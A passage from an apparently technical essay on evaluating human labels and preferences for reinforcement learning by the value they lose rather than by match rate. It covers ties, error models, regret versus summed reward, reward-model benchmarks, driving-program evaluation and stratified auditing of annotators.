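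The source of the values also affects which actions tie. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) compares an automatic measure of loss with human ratings in 176 states from a test of a language model. The automatic measure had a tie for best in 90 states, and the human ratings in one. If only exact ties count, an answer key from the human ratings would accept a single action in all but one state. The other 89 ties may be false, because an automatic measure can miss differences that people notice. They may also be real, because combined ratings can differ slightly even when people see no real difference between two actions. Values from ratings therefore need a tolerance, even if the scorer would have accepted only exact ties from a solver.

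### When the reward is what people are teaching

All these sources require a reward, or at least agreement on what a good outcome is, and the labels are often meant to supply exactly that. If the scorer could calculate the action values without the labels, the labels would hardly be needed. If the scorer instead infers the reward from the labels, the score is circular. In the running example, a reward fitted to B's labels would make Left the best action in s5, so B would be scored as losing no value.

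This objection is correct that value lost can't measure whether people want the right things. But value lost can still measure how good they are at getting what they want. One way to do this is to score them on a test task with a known reward and assume that their skill, or the quality of the interface, carries over to the real task.

*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) used a task of this kind, in which 28 people advised a robot on sorting objects into boxes. The robot received 10 points for a correctly sorted object and −10 for an incorrect one, so choosing the wrong box lost 20 points relative to choosing the right one. In the first experiments, the objects and boxes had matching colours, but the correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could measure. As the researchers intended, people were wrong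 about which box to use much more often than about approaching and grasping the objects.

Their algorithm doesn't rely on known action values to check the advice. Instead, it judges advice in retrospect by the total rewards of the learner's own episodes. For each action a that the person has advised in state s, it records R(s,a), the highest total reward of any episode in which the person gave that advice, and puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

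score = (R(s,a) − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

This method needs neither a solver nor a simulator that can restart from any state, but it is a crude substitute for an action value. One lucky episode can give bad advice a high score, because the recorded maximum never goes down. Bad advice can also look good until the learner finds something better by not following it.

Scherf and colleagues combined this score with a measure of how consistently a person gives the same advice in a state. In a simulated gridworld with one state where the advice was wrong, the combination helped when the wrong advice varied. When the wrong advice was always the same, the learner using the combination did no better than a baseline that relied more on its own policy over time, and both learned more slowly than a learner without advice. With the recorded advice from the colour-sorting experiments, the learner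 using the combination learned faster than the baseline, probably because the learner's state included weight but not colour, so advice based on colour kept changing within the same state. If the colours had led people to choose the same wrong box for every heavy object, the error would have been much harder to detect.

It would be unfair to blame people for the whole 20 points when they couldn't know the weights. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides an expected loss into two parts: what the action loses compared with the best choice given the actor's beliefs, and what knowing the true state would have been worth. Someone who knows that weight matters, but considers two boxes equally likely, loses 10 points on average, all from lack of information. If someone is instead certain that colour decides, both parts are zero by that person's own beliefs, and the division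 doesn't capture the real loss, which comes from a false belief. A scorer should calculate action values from the information the person had when judging the person, and from all available information when deciding whether to train on the label.

Another reply to the objection is to measure real outcomes on an audit sample. The scorer picks decisions at random, randomly chooses either the labelled action or an alternative for each, carries it out, and records something people care about, such as whether a repair holds. Someone still has to choose the outcome and put a number on it, but the measurement doesn't depend on the labels. The two actions can't be tried under identical random conditions in the real world, so small differences take too many trials to detect. If outcomes vary by 20 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 3,200 trials per action, while a 20-point difference takes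 8. An audit can therefore catch types of label that lose a lot of value, except where trying the action would be too dangerous.

If neither is possible, the scorer can calculate the value lost under several plausible rewards. Suppose a household robot can take a short route with a 2 percent chance of breaking a vase, or a safe route that takes 3 minutes longer. It can also wait 5 minutes and then take the short route. The robot loses 1 point per minute, but nobody has said how much the vase is worth.

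| Label recommends | Value lost if the vase is worth 50 | If it is worth 100 | If it is worth 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Safe route | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting, then the short route | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Waiting loses at least 5 points under every reward on the list, so it looks like a mistake whatever the vase is worth. The choice between the other two actions depends on the value of the vase, which is what the person is supposed to teach the robot, so neither label should count as an error, even if most other annotators chose differently. The list may also be incomplete. If a child is playing in the hallway and will be gone in five minutes, waiting could be the best advice, but none of the three rewards accounts for the child.

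## Scoring preferences between two behaviours

A preference endorses one behaviour over another, so a scorer should compare the chosen behaviour with the rejected one and not with the best one available:

value lost by a preference = 0 if the person chose the better behaviour, and D otherwise

D is the gap in value between the two behaviours. In s5 of the running example, preferring Wait to Left loses nothing, although Right is better than both. Preferring Left to Wait loses 80 points rather than the 85 between Left and Right, because Right wasn't one of the options.

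Each state in the example has three pairs of actions, for 15 comparisons in total. Two are ties, one in s1 and one in s3. The gaps in the other 13 range from 1 to 85 points and add up to 354. Suppose one annotator misjudges four pairs, all three in s4 and Left versus Right in s2. Another makes one mistake, preferring Left to Right in s5. On the 13 pairs without ties, the first annotator has a match rate of 69 percent and loses 5 points, while the second has a match rate of 92 percent and loses 85.

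### Ties and near-ties

When a person has to choose between two equally good behaviours, the answer key may mark one as correct for an irrelevant reason. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the error-free simulated labels favour the second segment if its return is higher and the first otherwise, so the first segment wins every tie. Someone who always picks the first segment when the two look equally good would get every tie right, while someone who always picks the second would get every tie wrong. A flawless annotator who picks at random between tied segments has an expected match rate of only 1 − t/2, where t is the share of tied pairs, which comes to 80 percent if 40 percent of pairs are tied.

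One remedy is to leave out close pairs. When Metz and colleagues simulated preferences, they dropped every pair whose returns differed by less than 10 percent of the standard deviation of returns. The 15 action values in the running example have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the same rule drops the six pairs with gaps of 2 points or less. Of the remaining nine pairs, the annotator who made four mistakes matches the key on all nine, and the annotator who made one mistake matches it on eight. The value lost barely changes, and the match rate now ranks the two annotators in the same order as the value lost does.

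If returns follow a bell curve and the pairs are random, this rule removes only about 6 percent of them. But some learners select which pairs are labelled, and they may select many close ones. A common method trains several reward models, which are programs that predict how good a behaviour is, and selects the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) shows under simplifying assumptions that this method favours pairs with similar returns. Each reward model turns its estimated difference in return into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest where the difference is zero, so errors of the same size in the estimates cause the most disagreement when the true returns are nearly equal. An annotator who labels pairs selected this way will therefore tend to have a lower match rate than an equally careful one who labels random pairs.

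Another remedy is to let people answer "equal". Knox and colleagues counted the answer "same" as half a preference for each side, so "equal" would lose half the gap. Someone who answers "equal" to all 15 comparisons loses 177 points, the same as guessing loses on average, and anyone who is right more often than not does better by choosing. Answering "equal" when the gap is 1 point loses only half a point. If the scorer also wants a match rate, the key needs a tolerance below which "equal" counts as correct. Choosing either side of such a pair should also count as correct, or the key will again penalize harmless answers.

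Knox and colleagues also let people answer "can't tell" and excluded those answers. "Same" is a judgement about the behaviours, and it is a serious mistake if one is 80 points better. "Can't tell" means the person has no judgement to give, so there is no value lost to score, but the scorer should report how often each person used it.

A neutral answer helps only if people use it. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that non-experts may not notice that two behaviours are similar, and will then give inconsistent preferences instead of a neutral answer. Some studies also discourage neutral answers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of robot behaviours and were supposed to avoid answering "equal". The screen showed the total reward of each segment to help them with difficult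 pairs. A scorer couldn't use those totals to check answers on close pairs, because the volunteers could read the answers off the screen.

### How errors depend on the gap

With two options, the model of human choice from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* becomes

P(wrong choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(bD))

where b plays the part of β, the person's reliability. Multiplying by the gap gives the expected loss:

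expected loss = D / (1 + exp(bD))

As D grows, each mistake loses more value, but mistakes become rarer. The expected loss rises until D ≈ 1.28/b, where it reaches about 0.278/b, and then falls. This annotator's average loss per label is therefore at most about 0.278/b, however large the gaps are.

A simpler model assumes the same error rate for every pair. Metz and colleagues recount that Christiano and colleagues, in influential work from 2017, simulated human error by reversing 10 percent of the labels. This table compares the two models with b = 1:

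| Gap D | Error rate if it depends on the gap | Expected loss | Fixed error rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.048 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.269 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.033 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Average | 25.0% | 0.117 | 10% | 0.203 |

If the three gaps are equally common, the annotator with a 75 percent match rate loses only slightly more than half as much value as the one with a 90 percent match rate. When the gap is 85 points, the second annotator still errs 10 percent of the time and loses an average of 8.5 points per label, while the first loses almost nothing.

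Other simulated teachers make errors in different patterns. Mu and colleagues' teacher answers at random if the returns of the two full runs differ by less than a threshold, and is otherwise always right. Its expected loss is D/2 below the threshold and zero above it. One of Li and colleagues' simulated teachers is wrong about a chosen share of the pairs, those that a reward model scores as closest. On those pairs it loses the whole gap, which is worse than a coin flip. The gap may also be large, because the reward model can give similar scores to a pair with very different true returns.

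Mu and colleagues had people watch pairs of videos and pick the one that better achieved a goal, such as making a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible. The smaller the difference in return between the videos, the less often people picked the one with the higher return. This contradicts a fixed error rate, but it doesn't establish exactly how the error rate changes with the gap or show that people are nearly perfect when the gap is large. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports human mistake rates between 5 and 10 percent. Those rates are averages, so they fit either a fixed error rate or one that falls as the gap grows.

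The difficulty of a comparison probably depends on more than the gap in value. Li and colleagues give the example of two robot videos that look nearly the same, except for a barely visible soccer ball. If the ball matters to the task, people may make a serious mistake on a pair that looks like a tie. They also expect people to struggle when strong forces on a robot's joints make its movements look unstable. Li and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated teachers and language models, so their results don't show how often people make such mistakes.

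People can also press the wrong key or get distracted. Suppose someone answers at random 2 percent of the time and otherwise follows the first model with b = 1. Half of the random answers are wrong, so on a pair with a gap of 85 points they lose 0.01 × 85 = 0.85 points per label on average. This is about three times the largest average loss that difficulty in judging a pair can cause. Rare lapses on pairs with large gaps can therefore lose more value than frequent mistakes on close pairs.

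To detect lapses, a scorer can include some pairs that are easy to tell apart and have a large gap. Someone with an error rate of 10 percent has a 0.5 percent chance of getting 50 such pairs right, while someone with an error rate of 0.7 percent has about a 71 percent chance.

### What makes one behaviour better

The better of two single actions is the one with the higher action value. Two longer segments can be compared by total reward collected, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return, or by regret, the total value lost through a segment's actions. These two measures can rank the same pair in opposite orders.

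Suppose two delivery vans start in the same place, six moves from their destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, arriving adds 50, and picking up a coin adds 1. The first van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on each. The second makes two moves towards it and finds no coins. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* illustrates the disagreement with a similar pair of behaviours.

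| | Away, with two coins | Towards, without coins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the segment | 0 | −2 |
| Moves still to go | 8 | 4 |
| Value of the final position | 42 | 46 |
| Regret, from a starting value of 44 | 2 | 0 |

The first van did better by 2 points on summed reward, but the second did better by 2 points on regret. Someone who prefers the first van therefore loses nothing on summed reward and 2 points on regret, so the scorer has to choose a measure before calling that label a mistake.

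The measures agree if both segments start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no randomness. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the dispute in much the same way, by simulating preferences between whole runs instead of short segments. But a preference between two long runs gives the learner less information about which actions made the difference.

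For short segments, regret seems the better measure of a label's quality, because summed reward doesn't account for where a segment ends, as with corrections. But calculating regret requires state values as well as rewards. Knox and colleagues also prove that labels based on summed reward can be perfectly consistent and still not be enough to identify the best action. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is the better action if a win gives 11 but not if it gives 9, yet by summed reward a win is better than the safe action and a loss is worse in both cases. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble if a win gives 11 and the safe action if it gives 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

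In that example, errors that become rarer as the gap grows would help, because their frequency gives information about the size of the gaps. Another of Knox and colleagues' arguments holds even with such errors. In a task that ends when the learner reaches a goal, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount. Preferences based on summed reward stay the same, but the best policy becomes to avoid the goal.

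### Which measure people use

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test the two measures on people. A van moved around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost money, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Participants first played the game to learn its rules, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

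They then tested how well each measure predicted preferences they hadn't used to fit it. The prediction error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Predictions based on regret gave the segment people chose a probability of roughly 57 percent, compared with roughly 54 percent for summed reward. Both probabilities are modest, partly because neither model allows for "same", so each of those answers adds an error of at least 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which summed reward alone can't explain.

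The researchers had told participants to maximize the van's financial outcome, which may have encouraged them to think beyond the end of the segment. People judging how a robot moves without being given a goal may use a different measure.

Knox and colleagues also trained learners on the preferences. With about 18 to 90 labels, learners that assumed regret reached near-optimal behaviour more often than learners that assumed summed reward. With about 180 or more, both always reached it. The comparison doesn't appear biased against summed reward, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help that method. Without those pairs, it did worse than choosing actions at random.

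Other studies have also found people disagreeing with summed reward. In *Residual Reward Models*, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower total in one kind of comparison, even though they could see the totals. The paper's explanation is that behaviour with a high reward can still look clumsy or indirect. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60 and 55 percent of the labels contradict the task's reward in two sets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, and attributes this to noise. But random guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time, so noise alone is a poor explanation for 60 percent unless the dataset is very small. Perhaps the people were judging something else, in which case many of these labels may not be mistakes.

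*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether people can learn to judge by a chosen measure. It uses the delivery game again and tries three approaches:

- *Showing the numbers.* About 40 people per group saw each segment's summed reward, its regret, or neither. Both numbers shifted preferences towards the corresponding measure. This isn't practical for real tasks, because it requires the reward that people are supposed to teach.
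- *Training.* Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the measures, and their preferences followed it more closely. In a follow-up, other groups trained on the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret didn't.
- *Changing the question.* Nine people per group answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording moved people slightly but significantly towards summed reward. The third moved them towards regret by an amount that could be chance.

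The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because in the spaceship game even untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed summed reward. The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual labels even though each person gave dozens, so the results leave a lot of uncertainty about how other people would respond.

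In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a different wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge how well things turned out, including luck. Instead, it significantly shifted them towards regret, which ignores luck. Scorers therefore can't assume that a question makes people use the measure it was written for.

A scorer can find out which measure a person uses by including a few practice pairs that rank differently under the two measures. If the instructions didn't specify a measure, it seems fairest to count a preference as a clear mistake only if it is wrong under both. The scorer can separately report the pairs on which the measures differ, with the value lost under each.

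### Preferences about language models

For language models, the choice of measure often doesn't matter. People usually compare complete answers, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the differences between the measures effectively disappear when each answer counts as a single step. The differences matter when people judge part of a longer chain of reasoning or a conversation with several turns.

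Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to partial reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the model could have written instead. A step that has earned no reward yet may therefore be preferable because it leads towards a correct answer. They also point out that some automatic labels rate a step by how often solutions that continue from it are correct. These labels already depend on what comes later, so treating them as immediate rewards is a mistake.

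Their definition of regret differs from the one used for value lost. For a partial solution s and a next step a, it is

regret = V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a)

where μ is the policy that actually wrote the solution. V* assumes the best possible continuation, while Q^μ assumes the continuation that this particular policy would produce. The values also include a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which the following example ignores. Suppose a perfect solver would reach the right answer 90 percent of the time both before and after a step, but the model that wrote the step would do so only 60 percent of the time. The step has a value lost of zero, but a regret of 0.3 by Kim and colleagues' definition. This may be closer to how people judge a clumsy writer's promising first step, but it has the usual drawback of scoring with an imperfect continuation policy.

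Kim and colleagues report consistent gains from their training method on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. Those gains are a reason to consider the method, but only indirect evidence that people judge by regret. For that claim, Kim and colleagues cite earlier research on how people imagine alternatives.

### Questions with several correct answers

Complete answers to the same question can still be equally good. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) test whether reward models handle such ties well. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. For the Ties part, they wrote 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

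The Ties score combines two requirements. Every correct answer has to score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers has to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red", "green" and "violet" scores of 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1, and the incorrect answer "brown" 3.8. It meets the first requirement because every correct answer scores higher than brown. But if the margin is the distance from the lowest correct answer to the highest incorrect one, it is only 0.3, while the spread among the correct answers is 0.9, so the model fails the second requirement. A system trained on these scores would gain more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet.

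Like a set-based score, the Ties score treats all incorrect answers alike, however harmful they are.

Some systems in the benchmark are language models that rate each answer from 1 to 10 and often give several the same rating. In the other parts of the benchmark, Malik and colleagues give half a point when the correct answer ties with one wrong answer for the top rating. This is the same convention as counting half the gap as value lost when a person answers "equal".

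The 21 top systems that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on Ties. A version of LMUnit, a language model trained to judge answers, scored highest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest. Skywork-Reward-V2, which had the best overall average, scored 81.2. Ties has only 102 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The training data appear to make a large difference, though. Malik and colleagues' best reward models based on Qwen 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on one set of preferences, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both.

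These scores are from 2025 and aren't a guide to the newest systems. Researchers still use the benchmark, but not always the Ties questions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes them, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves them out because they don't fit its evaluation. Leaving them out can change which system scores higher. In the 2025 results, the LMUnit version with the highest Ties score averaged 80.5 overall, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. Without Ties, Gemini leads, 79.2 to 78.5.

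## Combining label scores into a verdict on an annotator or dataset

Decisions such as whether to keep an annotator or reject a dataset require a summary of the value lost across hundreds of labels. The mean is the obvious choice, and a much better one than the match rate. But it doesn't distinguish many small mistakes from a few terrible ones, and it depends on which states people happened to label. A sample of ordinary size can also easily miss the worst errors.

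### How often and how much

A match rate is a very poor measure of harm. In the running example, each of the five states has two actions that differ from the reference action, so there are ten ways to match the answer key in exactly four states. The one miss loses 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 20, 30, 40 or 85 points. With a match rate of 80 percent, the mean value lost can therefore be as low as 0 or as high as 17 points per label, and B is the worst case.

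More generally, if the reference actions are all optimal and no action loses more than M points, an annotator with match rate m has a mean value lost of at most

(1 − m) × M

With M = 85, even a 99 percent match rate allows a mean loss of 0.85 points, more than four times A's mean loss at a 40 percent match rate.

It helps to split the mean into frequency and severity:

mean value lost = share of labels that lose value × mean loss among those labels

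For A this is 20% × 1 = 0.2 points, and for B it is 20% × 85 = 17 points. The two annotators make mistakes equally often, so the difference is entirely in how severe the mistakes are. Many small losses may mean only that the options are hard to tell apart, while a rare large loss is more likely to come from a missing fact or a confusing control in one kind of situation, which someone can find and fix.

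### What to report together

The mean can be identical for people who make very different mistakes. Suppose annotators X, Y and Z each give 1,000 labels:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that lose value | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Loss on each of them | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of labels that lose value | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean value lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean loss of the worst 1% of labels | 2 | 10 | 100 |
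| Share of labels losing 20 points or more | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A scorer should report all four summary figures in the lower rows. The mean should come first because, with the right weights, it equals the value a learner loses per decision by copying the labels. The share of labels that lose value shows how many labels need correcting.

The mean loss over the worst 1 percent of labels, called expected shortfall in finance, measures how severe the largest losses are. It is better than the single worst loss for comparing people, because someone who gives 10,000 labels has more chances to make a terrible mistake than someone who gives 100. With only 100 labels, the worst 1 percent is a single label, so the scorer should also list the worst labels and check each one. Some may turn out to be errors in the action values.

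The share of labels with losses above a harm threshold ties the points to something people care about, such as an injury or a broken machine. Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the labels. This share leaves out all losses below the threshold, including Y's hundred 10-point losses.

*Counterfactual Quotient Models* plots, for each program it tests, the share of decisions that lose no more than a given amount of value. A scorer can draw the same curve for an annotator's labels and read three measures from it. The height of the curve at zero is the share of labels that lose no value. At the harm threshold, the gap between the curve and 100 percent is the share of labels that lose more than the threshold. The total area between the curve and the 100 percent line is the mean value lost.

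None of these figures can show how severe an error was if the rating scale has already removed that information. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters graded three possible routes for a car in each of many difficult traffic situations. Each route started with 10 points and lost 2 for a safety, legal or reaction-time violation and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters could deduct more when several faults combined. A driving program then gets the highest grade that its closeness to any of the rated routes earns it, with a minimum of 4. A program that turned right where all three rated routes turned left got a 4, and so did one that drove fast through the unrated space between two rated manoeuvres. A crash would also get at least a 4. The mean of such grades can look respectable however bad the worst cases were, so the scorer should at least report how often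 the minimum applied.

### Normalising without losing severity

A loss of 17 points can't be interpreted without knowing the task, so scorers like to put losses on a common scale. One way is to divide each loss by the stakes of its state, which scores the best action 0 and the worst action 1 in every state, however small the stakes.

Dividing each loss by the largest possible loss in that state brings back the problem that value lost was supposed to solve. Saying Wait in s4 loses 2 of a possible 2 points, and saying Left in s5 loses 85 of a possible 85, so both score 1. An annotator whose only mistake was Wait in s4 would get the same total as B. Equal losses can also get different scores. Saying Right in s4 and saying Left in s2 each lose 1 point, but the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.025.

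Dividing by the stakes might be reasonable in an interface test, where a slip is equally informative wherever it happens. Even there, a label's score is undefined when all the actions tie, and when they nearly tie, a tiny error in the estimated values can change it from 0 to 1.

Dividing every loss by the same number avoids this, because it preserves the ratios between losses. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* uses the following score for programs that choose actions in four simulated control tasks:

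normalised regret = mean value lost / standard deviation of all action values

The standard deviation covers all the tested states, actions and rewards in a task. In the running example it is about 22.4 points, so A scores 0.009 and B scores 0.76. Wait in s4 counts as 0.09 and Left in s5 as 3.8, so the second mistake is still 42.5 times as bad as the first.

The paper reports this score alongside accuracy, the share of decisions on which the program picks the action with the highest simulated return. Accuracy counts any other choice as an error, even if its return is nearly as high. The six learned programs rank in the same order on both scores in all four tasks.

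The split into frequency and severity suggests why. In Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole, a program called Task-TD was wrong 16 percent of the time and one called COCOA 36 percent. Dividing each program's normalised regret by its error rate gives a mean loss per error of about 0.09 for Task-TD and 0.24 for COCOA, so the program that made more mistakes also made worse ones. We would expect this if the programs' estimates are noisy everywhere, because more noise makes errors both more common and larger. An annotator like B, who is reliable except for one dangerous blind spot, doesn't fit this pattern. The paper tested no people, so its result gives little support for ranking annotators by match rate.

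Similar accuracies went with very different losses across tasks. COCOA was right 63 percent of the time in Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, and 64 percent of the time in Cartpole, but its normalised regret was 0.019 in Reacher and 0.085 in Cartpole. Part of that gap could come from dividing by the standard deviation, which also reflects how much better some states are than others. If every action in s1 were worth 1,000 points more, each label would lose the same value as before, but the standard deviation would rise from 22 to about 405 and B's score would fall from 0.76 to 0.04.

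To compare annotators on different tasks, it seems better to divide each annotator's mean loss by the mean loss of someone who guesses at random in the same states. In the running example, the divisor is 12.3 points, which gives 0.016 for A and 1.39 for B. Adding 1,000 points to a state doesn't change the divisor. But if the task includes absurd actions that nobody would choose, random guessing loses much more and every annotator looks good.

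### Labels from some states, decisions in others

The performance-difference lemma weights losses by the learner's visits to each state, while a plain mean weights them by how many labels people gave there. To correct for this, the scorer multiplies each label's loss by

weight = share of the learner's visits to the state / share of the labels from that state

In the running example, each state supplies 20 percent of an annotator's labels. If the learner reaches s5 in only 2 percent of its decisions, B's label there gets a weight of 0.1, and B's mean value lost falls from 17 to 1.7 points.

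The mean label score doesn't cover states where nobody gave a label. If the learner spends 30 percent of its time in such states, anyone reporting the mean should report that figure with it.

Research on self-driving cars shows how large the difference can be. Many driving programs learn by imitating recorded drives, and the easy way to test them is to compare their plans with what the human driver did. This is an *open-loop* test, in which the program's mistakes never change what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the program drives a simulated car, so its mistakes do affect what happens next. These studies score programs rather than human labels, but an open-loop test has much the same weaknesses as a match rate. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests evaluate the program in states the expert reached, while closed-loop tests evaluate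 it in states it reached itself, and that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives.

Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 driving programs for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) and compared their steering errors on recorded expert drives with how often they reached their destination in a simulator. Among the half with the smallest errors, the correlation was only 0.39 in size, where 1 would be perfect. Leaving out the worst programs may have weakened the correlation, but it rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when the test used side cameras as well as the front one. Both changes show a program views that a well-driven car seldom has.

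Two of the programs had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed every time, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief, large error in a turn hardly affects an average over a long drive.

An action's distance from the reference action is a poor guide to how much value it loses, and giving large steering errors more weight didn't help. Squared error, which does this, was the measure with the 0.39 correlation, while absolute error reached 0.61. Weighting errors by the car's speed didn't help either.

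Driving programs are much better than they were in 2018, but there is still a gap between how well they plan on recorded drives and how well they drive themselves. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked at four leading programs that had scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges four-second plans made from recorded drives. The human driver scored 94.5. On NAVSIM, 86 to 95 percent of the programs' plans for turns succeeded. When the same programs drove themselves in simulations built from real streets, they passed only 9 to 68 percent of the turns, depending on the program and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

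Gao and colleagues measured one program's error rate in both sets of states. Inside junctions, its plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path in 2 to 3 percent of frames when the car was where the human had been, and in 12 percent when the car was where the program's own driving had taken it.

The researchers also changed the car's position to see which errors mattered. Turning the car 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made three programs fail 18 to 32 percent of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the car was turned to one particular side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused 1 failure in 176 runs. Small corrections to the heading of the plans rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while corrections of the same size made randomly to the left or right rescued 3. Most programs steer back after an error of this size on a straight road, but inside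 a junction it can make them fail the turn.

Results are better for scores that take consequences into account. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results and found no significant relation between a program's distance from the recorded route and its closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven programs, although the figures in their table give about −0.14. The NAVSIM score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight programs. The samples are tiny and contain different programs, so this comparison is only suggestive. A score will also favour whoever has the faults it leaves out. One very cautious program came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute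 to penalties for slowness that NAVSIM lacks.

This is compatible with Gao and colleagues. A score can rank programs roughly correctly without showing that nearly all of them fail at turning. Even distance from the recorded route may be enough to identify a very bad program. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the program with the largest distance error also drove worst, although the one with the smallest error didn't drive best.

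A scorer can reveal such weaknesses by reporting results for each kind of decision. When Codevilla and colleagues tested three existing programs on real dashboard videos, the best chose the driver's action 83 percent of the time and the worst 78 percent. On straight stretches both did so 90 percent of the time, but in turns the best did so 51 percent of the time and the worst 32 percent.

The breakdown is useful even when the program drives by itself. On HUGSIM, one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, two programs both scored 0.46, but one passed 51 percent of the turns and the other 68 percent. Failed turns account for only 8 to 12 percent of the score that programs lose there, because most of the loss depends on how they react to scripted traffic. Whoever wrote the traffic scenarios therefore set the weights in the average.

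### Errors too rare for an ordinary sample

Suppose 1 label in 1,000 loses 85 points and the rest lose nothing. The true mean value lost is 0.085. A batch of 500 labels contains no costly error with probability

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so about three times out of five, the annotator appears to be perfect. If the batch contains one costly error, the estimated mean is 0.17, twice the truth. No batch of 500 can give the right answer.

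Finding no serious errors in 500 labels isn't strong evidence that they are rare. If 0.6 percent of labels were that bad, a batch of 500 would still contain none of them about 5 percent of the time. The mean value lost could therefore plausibly be as high as 0.5 points. If serious errors occur once in 1,000 labels, the scorer has to check about 3,000 labels to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

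It is more efficient to check labels where an error could lose a lot of value, and the stakes of a state show where that is before anyone has checked a label. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, called the same quantity state importance and used it to decide when a trained program should advise a beginner if it could do so only a fixed number of times. In one version, the teacher saved its advice for states whose importance reached a threshold. In Pac-Man, importance peaked periodically during a game, since some moves can lose the game or score a lot of points while others hardly matter. Torrey and Taylor credit the measure to Clouse, who had used it to approximate how confident a learner was, but they calculated it from the teacher's action values instead.

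A scorer can use stakes in the same way to decide which labels to check. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 2 percent come from high-stakes states, and there is time to value 500 of them carefully. The scorer picks 250 at random from each group:

| | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels | 2% | 98% |
| Labels checked | 250 | 250 |
| Errors that lose 85 points | 12 | 0 |
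| Errors that lose 1 point | 0 | 50 |
| Mean value lost | 4.08 | 0.20 |

The plain mean of the 500 losses is 2.14 points, which is far too high because half the sample comes from 2 percent of the dataset. Weighting each group by its true share gives

0.02 × 4.08 + 0.98 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.03, compared with 0.12 for 500 labels picked at random from the whole dataset. A random sample would need more than 6,000 labels to be as precise. If the verdict is about a particular learner, the scorer should replace the 2 and 98 percent with the corresponding shares of that learner's visits.

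Rough action values are enough for sorting the states into groups, because only the 500 checked labels need accurate ones. If some large errors end up in the low-stakes group, the estimate is still right on average, provided every label had a known chance of selection, but it is much less precise. One 85-point error among the 250 low-stakes labels would add 0.33 to the estimate and more than double it. Leaving out the low-stakes group would be worse, because errors there would never be found.

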